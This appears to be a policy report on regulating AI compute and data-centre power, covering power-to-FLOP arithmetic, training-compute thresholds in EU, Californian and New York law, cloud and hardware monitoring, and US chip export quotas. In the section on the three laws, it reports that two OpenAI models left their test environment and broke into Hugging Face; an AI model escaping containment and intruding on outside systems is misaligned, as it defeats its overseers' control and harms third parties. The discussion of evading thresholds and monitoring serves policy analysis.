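# Regulating large-scale compute and planning power for data centres

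## How computing power and electricity are linked

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, which need electricity. Compute, short for computing power, usually refers to these chips and the arithmetic they do to train and run AI models. Governments have started to regulate both compute and electricity. For compute, they license chip exports, fund public machines for researchers and require developers to report large training projects. For electricity, they decide which data centres may connect to the grid, how soon, and who pays for the new lines and power plants. The two sets of rules are linked because a data centre's electricity supply limits how much compute it can run. For a given type of chip, a short calculation gives this limit to within a factor of about two.

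### What an AI data centre contains

The building block of an AI data centre is the rack, a cabinet of computers wired to act as one machine. NVIDIA designed one common current model, the GB300 NVL72, which several manufacturers sell. HPE, one of those manufacturers, lists its contents as 72 AI chips, 36 ordinary processors, nine trays of switches that carry data between the chips, and eight power shelves. By HPE's specification, the rack is 2.5 metres tall, weighs about a tonne and a half and draws 132 kilowatts. A rack in a data centre without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

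The chips use so much power in so small a space that fans cannot carry away the heat. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. A substation connects the site to the grid, and rows of diesel generators provide backup during power cuts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports repeated swings in power demand of more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are adding batteries.

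Power is the rate at which energy is used or supplied, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Energy is power multiplied by time. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, which a 1 GW supply delivers in a thousand hours, or roughly six weeks.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the largest AI data centres by the power available to their computing equipment. The right-hand column converts their chips into the equivalent number of H100s, an older NVIDIA chip used as a common yardstick.

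| Site | Owner | Computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking of AI data centres by power capacity changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, placed Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

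Data centres are often owned by one company and used by another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents computing power at New Carlisle, and OpenAI rents it at Abilene. A regulator who wants to know what a site is used for may therefore have to ask both the owner and the user.

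Training and inference both need sites like these. Training, which builds the model, keeps thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers pack them close together on fast links. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. But a model in high demand needs thousands of them in specialised buildings.

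OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Within research, most compute goes to experiments and abandoned models. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that, for three developers with usable figures, the final training run took less than a quarter of research spending on compute. A rule that covers only final training runs would therefore not apply to most compute use.

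### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a campus has a supply of P watts. Pumps, chillers, transformers and lights take some of it before it reaches a computer. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of the facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the site needs 1.2 watts at the gate for every watt of computing. If each chip, together with its share of the rack, network and storage, needs p watts, the number of chips is

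N = P / (p × PUE)

Each chip has a peak speed F, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. No real job reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation, u, is the fraction they achieve. Over t seconds the campus performs

C = N × F × u × t

Take a campus of 1 GW with chips that need 2 kW each, a PUE of 1.2, a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 35% utilisation and a training run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

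N = 1,000,000,000 / (2,000 × 1.2) ≈ 417,000 chips

C = 417,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP, which is also a legal threshold. This campus would pass that amount in a little over three days.

The figure of 2 kW per chip is close to published figures. HPE's 132 kW for 72 chips comes to 1.83 kW each, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for computing equipment outside the servers, which makes 2.09 kW. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW, although this includes a share of cooling that the PUE already covers. The PUE of 1.2 is Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies at peak load. For other operators it assumes 1.4, which would reduce the campus to 357,000 chips. Google's PUE for 2025 was much lower, at 1.09, but that is an annual average, and a site must have enough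 power for its hottest afternoon.

NVIDIA's specification lists the rack's peak speed as 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, which is twice the value above. This is a "sparse" figure, which includes the speed-up from a shortcut for skipping zeros that training runs rarely use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the ordinary "dense" speed is half the headline figure for the preceding GB200 rack, which has the same headline figure. Using the sparse figure in the formula would double the estimate for the campus.

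Utilisation is the least certain input. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on software for large training runs, gives 857 × 10^12 FLOP per second per GB200 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, about 34% of peak. The measurement used 256 chips and forced the work to spread evenly across the model, and a real run on hundreds of thousands of chips will probably have lower utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% for one model in steady running and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, the campus would perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in its 90 days.

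Other changes raise the total. To Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which double the GB300's peak speed. The gain in practice is smaller, since the Megatron Core tests reached only 25% of the 8-bit peak. NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. NVIDIA plans on 40,000 of the rack's chips per 100 MW, or 400,000 per gigawatt. That is nearly the same number as before, but each chip is much faster.

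| Chip and number format | Chips | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 16-bit (reference campus) | 417,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 35% | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| GB300, 16-bit, low utilisation | 417,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 18% | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 417,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 25% | 4 × 10^27 |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 400,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 35% | 4.4 × 10^27 |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 400,000 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 25% | 1.4 × 10^28 |

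The utilisation in the last row is a guess from the older chip. At 35% the total would be 1.9 × 10^28.

With a PUE of 1.2, the reference campus has 833 MW for computing, and its chips are equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s. These figures are close to those for a real site, Stargate Abilene, which has 824 MW and the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s. Epoch AI uses much the same arithmetic, so the match supports the inputs more than the method. New Carlisle has a fifth fewer H100-equivalents than Abilene but a quarter more power, probably because Amazon fills its sites with chips of its own design.

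A limit on megawatts only roughly limits compute, because each generation of chips does more computation with the same power. OpenAI's power use grew roughly tenfold, from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold over the same period.

A 1 GW campus would use 8.76 TWh of electricity a year at full load, and about 7 TWh at an average load of 80%. That average is at the upper end of the evidence. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives 70–80% of rated power as the average for machines in a large training run, while Epoch AI puts typical consumption across the sites it tracks at 60–80% of capacity. At 60%, the campus would use 5.3 TWh a year. In either case, its supply must be able to deliver the full gigawatt.

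### Why electricity use rises while each task needs less

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The reference campus would account for about 1.4% of that. Data centre consumption grew by 17% that year, and by 50% at sites that focus on AI. Total world electricity demand grew by 3% over the same year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

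The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of global demand, with the AI-focused share tripling. The increase equals the consumption of some 66 campuses of the reference size. The projection implies growth of about 14% a year, slower than in 2025, because the agency expects shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections to hold back construction. Such forecasts have been wrong before, but there is little doubt that consumption will rise.

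Energy per task has meanwhile fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the same report. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year, not much more than half of what the single campus uses, so text replies alone cannot explain the growth. According to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), today's data centres use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

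Electricity use can rise even as energy per task falls, because more people use AI and they ask more of it. Large providers reported three times as many active users over the year. Video generation, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that carry out long tasks can each use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. As a rough calculation, if energy per task falls to a tenth and electricity use at AI sites still rises by half, the amount of work, counted in tasks of the old kind, has grown about fifteenfold. The tripling of users accounts for a factor of three, so the remaining factor of five has to come from heavier use per person and from training. Developers also use part of every efficiency gain for larger models, as Ostrovsky observes, and the better models then attract more customers.

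On this evidence, efficiency standards for chips or models would not reliably reduce the sector's total electricity demand. They would make each task cheaper, and as costs have fallen so far, users have run more tasks and more demanding ones.

### Why governments can regulate compute

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware is the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and industry. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), concedes that readers have reason to suspect a bias towards developers' interests. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also depends on. They give four reasons.

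Compute is **detectable**. The biggest AI clusters used to draw dozens of megawatts and now draw over a thousand. Epoch AI finds such sites on satellite images by their chillers, generators and substations. Its researchers count the fans to estimate cooling capacity, then use that to estimate the megawatts available to the computing equipment and the number of chips. This is the formula above with one extra step at the start. They estimate that their megawatt figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and that their database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Satellite images do not show what the chips are computing, and an owner could hide a site by building it underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost.

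Computing power is **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Computing power is also **quantifiable**, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while there is no such measure for a research team's talent.

The last reason is a **concentrated supply chain**. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and NVIDIA designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors. The NVIDIA figure overstates the company's share of AI compute because it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The argument is stronger for manufacturing, because a rival would need many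 years and billions of dollars to replace ASML's machines.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let a government do three things. Visibility is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. Allocation is changing who gets compute and for what, through subsidies to universities or a public reserve of chips. Enforcement is ensuring that rules are followed. The enforcement proposals are the least mature. One would limit how many other chips a chip can connect to, and another would require several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. The researchers offer all of these as options to explore, and disagree about which are desirable.

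Electricity has some of the same properties as computing power. A utility can meter it and refuse to supply it, and whoever decides the order in which data centres connect to the grid is also allocating compute, even if unintentionally. But a meter can't show whether a megawatt-hour was used to train a dangerous model or to stream films.

The most serious objection is that a fixed threshold catches fewer of the intended systems over time, because better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the compute that any given capability requires. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as larger training runs produce better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with enormous sites. That is a fair answer for the newest models, but it doesn't address last year's capabilities, which take less and less compute to reproduce. It also doesn't address specialised systems. AlphaFold 2,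 which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which the reference campus could perform in less than five minutes.

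## Reporting duties and checks on how compute is used

Despite these weaknesses, several laws on advanced AI start from a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. They use compute because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A threshold shows them earlier which runs deserve attention, and spares smaller developers the paperwork.

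### How a developer counts training compute

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards it. Developers calculate the total themselves, and as a rule they include all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the use of other models to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100.

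Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available data. They may also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs.

The Commission suggests two methods of estimation. One is the formula used above for the reference campus. The other starts from the design of the model. For many large language models,

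C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold.

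An estimate may be out by up to 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Every operation counts the same at any numerical precision, so a developer can't halve the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

The 1 GW reference campus would pass either of the thresholds now in law within a week:

| Campus of 1 GW | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
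|---|---|---|
| GB300, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 7.6 hours | 3.2 days |
| GB300, 16-bit, 18% utilisation | 15 hours | 6.2 days |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit, 25% utilisation | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

On the inputs in the first row, a developer willing to wait 90 days could reach 10^26 FLOP with 35 MW and about 14,700 GB300 chips. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take 3.5 MW and about 20 racks, which fit in one room. This is awkward for a regulator because a run at either threshold needs a far smaller site than the enormous ones that satellites can pick out.

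### The European, Californian and New York laws

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Counting from when the developer learns this matters because, if the two weeks began only when the reference campus passed the threshold, the run could reach 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP before the notice was due.

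Above the threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps identify ordinary general-purpose models, which carry lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

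The European duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may cover even models they never release.

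California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

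| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million |
| Start of duties | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
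| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million. The American fines are small compared with the cost of a frontier model, so those laws probably rely more on publicity and the consequences of being caught making a false statement.

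In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Both could bring in information that developers leave out of their own reports.

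### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents compute, the cloud provider also has records of its use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A provider would verify its customers' identities, keep records of their use, check some of their claims and cut off those who break the rules.

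Providers already record the type and number of chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. These records are enough to roughly estimate the compute used. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes about 32 million chip-hours on GB300 chips at 35% utilisation, so a provider could raise an alert at, say, half that number of chip-hours without reading any of the customer's code.

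Network traffic and power use also help to separate training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers in that test were not trying to hide what they were running. Even without evasion, a 5% error rate can produce more false alarms than detections when undeclared training is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would find 95 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

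A provider can't see what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. It also can't see what the same customer is doing on a rival's cloud. Many of the most advanced developers own their data centres or work in close partnership with the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but then the provider and the customer are the same firm, so the provider's records are no longer independent of the customer's.

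The United States came close to requiring such checks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to report foreign training runs, but it left in place a January 2021 order that gave the identity checks a separate legal basis. Ansari treats the episode as proof that reporting by cloud companies is feasible. That seems too generous, since a rule that never took full effect can't show how accurate the reports would have been. The plan also had a major gap, because it didn't cover American customers.

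### Checking the hardware

Regulators who don't want to rely on company records have several other sources of evidence, at very different stages of readiness. Ansari's review rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. The ratings summarise published work and take the more cautious view where sources disagree. Some mechanisms appear in two rows because they have an easy version and a hard version.

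| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage records; sorting workloads where customers cooperate; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting above a compute threshold |
| Near-term | Sorting workloads where customers try to evade; customer identity checks; software checks of chip location; a chip registry; remote checks using existing commercial security features; limits on cluster size outside the chip; wider controls on chipmaking supplies |
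| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; secure areas of a chip that prove what it ran; cryptographic proof of training; a separate "guarantee processor"; remote checks that resist a hostile state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a run by several parties; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

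The mechanisms in the top row mostly show that a large computer exists and is busy. Power data alone, for example, cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no study that measures how often using such data would lead to false alarms.

Inspectors and auditors can examine compute use more closely. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymous usage reports, backed by random challenges to individual chips. A chip that fails to solve a cryptographic puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Some developers are offering access without a legal requirement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes figures on how it divides its compute and announces a plan to embed evaluators from several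 outside organisations. Embedded evaluators could learn more than any meter would reveal, but a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily.

Checks of chip location are the most practical of the newer ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

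d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. A slow reply proves nothing, since the network may simply be congested, so the method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. One estimate in Ansari's review is that several dozen servers would do, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Someone who extracted the secret key could still answer from another location, which is why versions with strong protection against tampering fall into the research row.

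These checks would mainly help enforce export controls, by showing that a chip sold to one country has not been moved to another. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the legislation gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. It also requires exporters to report chips that have been diverted or tampered with. It does not cover what a chip computes, so even full compliance would not help a regulator enforce a training threshold.

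For that, the chip itself would have to count its operations. One design places thousands of security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of operations runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a guarantee processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world, where it can record every instruction. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that chips already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and a dishonest owner could probably alter them.

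In a different approach, the developer provides evidence about the whole training run by saving copies of the model at intervals. An inspector then repeats some of the training steps between copies to confirm that they lead from one copy to the next. This would link a declared model to a declared amount of compute, but nobody has yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient enough for a regulator to use.

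By an estimate in the same review, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip counting, and it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A programme that began today would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034. Companies and criminal groups might by then find it cheaper to comply than to cheat, but a state with a specialised laboratory could still break into individual chips. Ansari argues that tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, which is also the standard for nuclear safeguards. That standard is sensible for a treaty with inspections, but without them nobody would be there to find the traces.

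### Whether training compute still indicates capability

Measuring compute more accurately is of little use if training compute no longer tracks what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

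This is the best evidence so far against the American threshold. Frontier developers usually keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic has little to gain from publishing a figure that could lead to tighter rules. SB 53 may still cover the company, because the law applies to a developer once it trains one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish model reports and report incidents concern frontier models, so they can exclude a highly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold.

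*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, points out that the disclosure is also a problem for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, monitors have to find sites of about 35 MW, not 1 GW. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. He is right, which limits what anyone can infer about those models, but his point does little to help a regulator who cares about the models just below them.

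A developer can also shift compute from training to inference, when the model is in use. A model that reasons for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do better on hard problems with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, with illustrative numbers, that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. The reference campus would perform 10^24 operations in 46 minutes. None of the threshold regimes that the paper compares attaches any duty to inference compute.

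Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer could train a large parent model, never sell it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model for the market. Under the European guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent has a trillion parameters and writes a trillion tokens of data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the smaller model's total, a fifth of the threshold, even if the parent took 10^26 or more to train. If Andrš is right about unreleased models, the Commission may be able to regulate the parent directly, but the smaller model sold to the public could still escape the duties for systemic risk.

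Splitting a training run across several clouds is a weaker objection to thresholds themselves, because the developer's legal total stays the same wherever the chips are. It is a serious problem for customer checks, though, because each provider would see only a small customer unless providers shared their records. One analysis that Ansari cites gives the hypothetical example of dividing the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether the same methods can work for frontier models.

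Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points, but answer that a threshold only selects models for closer examination, and that examiners then assess how dangerous they are. This is a good reply to the objection that compute measures risk badly, but it doesn't address models below the threshold. Belfield conceded in 2024 that the case for regulation based on compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic reports that they have.

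Regulators could also update the threshold, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. In a study for the Commission, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep it focused on a few models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months and found that the Commission had not committed to any change. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold for large developers, 10^25 FLOP instead of the 10^26 used in American laws. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

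Both sides have a point. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary models as compute gets cheaper would also miss capable models trained with little compute. Anthropic suggests pairing a low compute threshold with a test of company size, which would ease the conflict by covering efficient models from the leading companies while exempting universities and small firms. It would still miss a dangerous model from a small company, so regulators would also need some way to act on capability directly.

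Other measures could supplement compute, although each would miss some risks. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would indicate how widely harm could spread, but a model that helps to design a weapon could do serious harm with only one user. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

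Direct tests of capability avoid these blind spots, and the EU can already legally act on the results because the Commission can designate a model at any level of compute. Finding the right models and enough people to test them is difficult. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

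## Export licences and national quotas for AI chips

A government can use export licences to control which buyers abroad may have AI chips. This control comes earlier than reporting duties, which cover training runs that a developer has already planned. The United States has more of this power than any other country, because American companies design most AI chips and nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system and rewrote the rules for AI chips twice in 2026.

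### How a chip licence works

An exporter starts with the chip. US rules score it by total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each operation has half as many bits, so the score stays the same. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

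According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the main control covers any chip that scores at least 4,800, or that scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4, so it exceeds both the 4,800 score limit and the 5.92 density limit more than threefold.

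The rules also depend on the destination and the end user. They are strictest for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rules for China also apply to its subsidiaries in other countries. Military users and companies on government blacklists face further restrictions.

If a sale needs a licence, the Commerce Department reviews the application with other departments. They normally grant the licence under a "presumption of approval" and refuse it under a "presumption of denial". Case-by-case review has no default outcome. An approval can carry conditions on physical security, resale and who may use the chips remotely. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to NVIDIA chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

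Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a company from trading in American goods.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

Until 2025, US export controls on AI chips applied to only a minority of countries. The AI Diffusion Framework, issued in the Biden administration's last week, would have required a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere and rationed them by country. It is still the most explicit attempt by any government to decide how much compute other countries may have.

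The AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in allied countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries were subject to a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 of these countries. They included India, Switzerland and Israel, and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

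Each capped country could install up to 790 million TPP under licence from 2025 to the end of 2027. An H100 is rated at 15,824 TPP, so this quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. It could double if the country's government gave security assurances that satisfied the US government. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year needed no licence, and the bureau planned to count only licensed chips towards the quota.

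Data-centre operators that passed a security review could buy far more. Operators approved for a single country each had their own rising allowance, which did not count towards the national quota:

| Route for a capped country | Limit (million TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Licensed sales with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
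| One approved operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| One approved operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| One approved operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The quota therefore restricted exports much less than it appeared to. By 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times as many chips as the national quota allowed, and a country could have several such operators. Even under the small-order exemption, 30 buyers each ordering the maximum for one year would together have received more chips than the country's three-year quota allowed. The bureau wanted the quota to push buyers into the approval scheme, where they would have to meet its security standards.

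Companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a broader approval covering data centres in most of the world. Approved companies could keep no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

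The framework also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The restriction covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless their developers published the weights.

The national quotas would probably have let capped countries train frontier models, although the bureau said that they would allow any model "short of the frontier". A country's full quota of 49,924 H100s, in one cluster at 35% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in 67 days, and by Anthropic's account most of its 2026 models took fewer. The rules would have let a country use its whole quota to train one such model, but that quota was less than 5% of the computing power of the 1 GW reference campus.

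### Withdrawal and replacement

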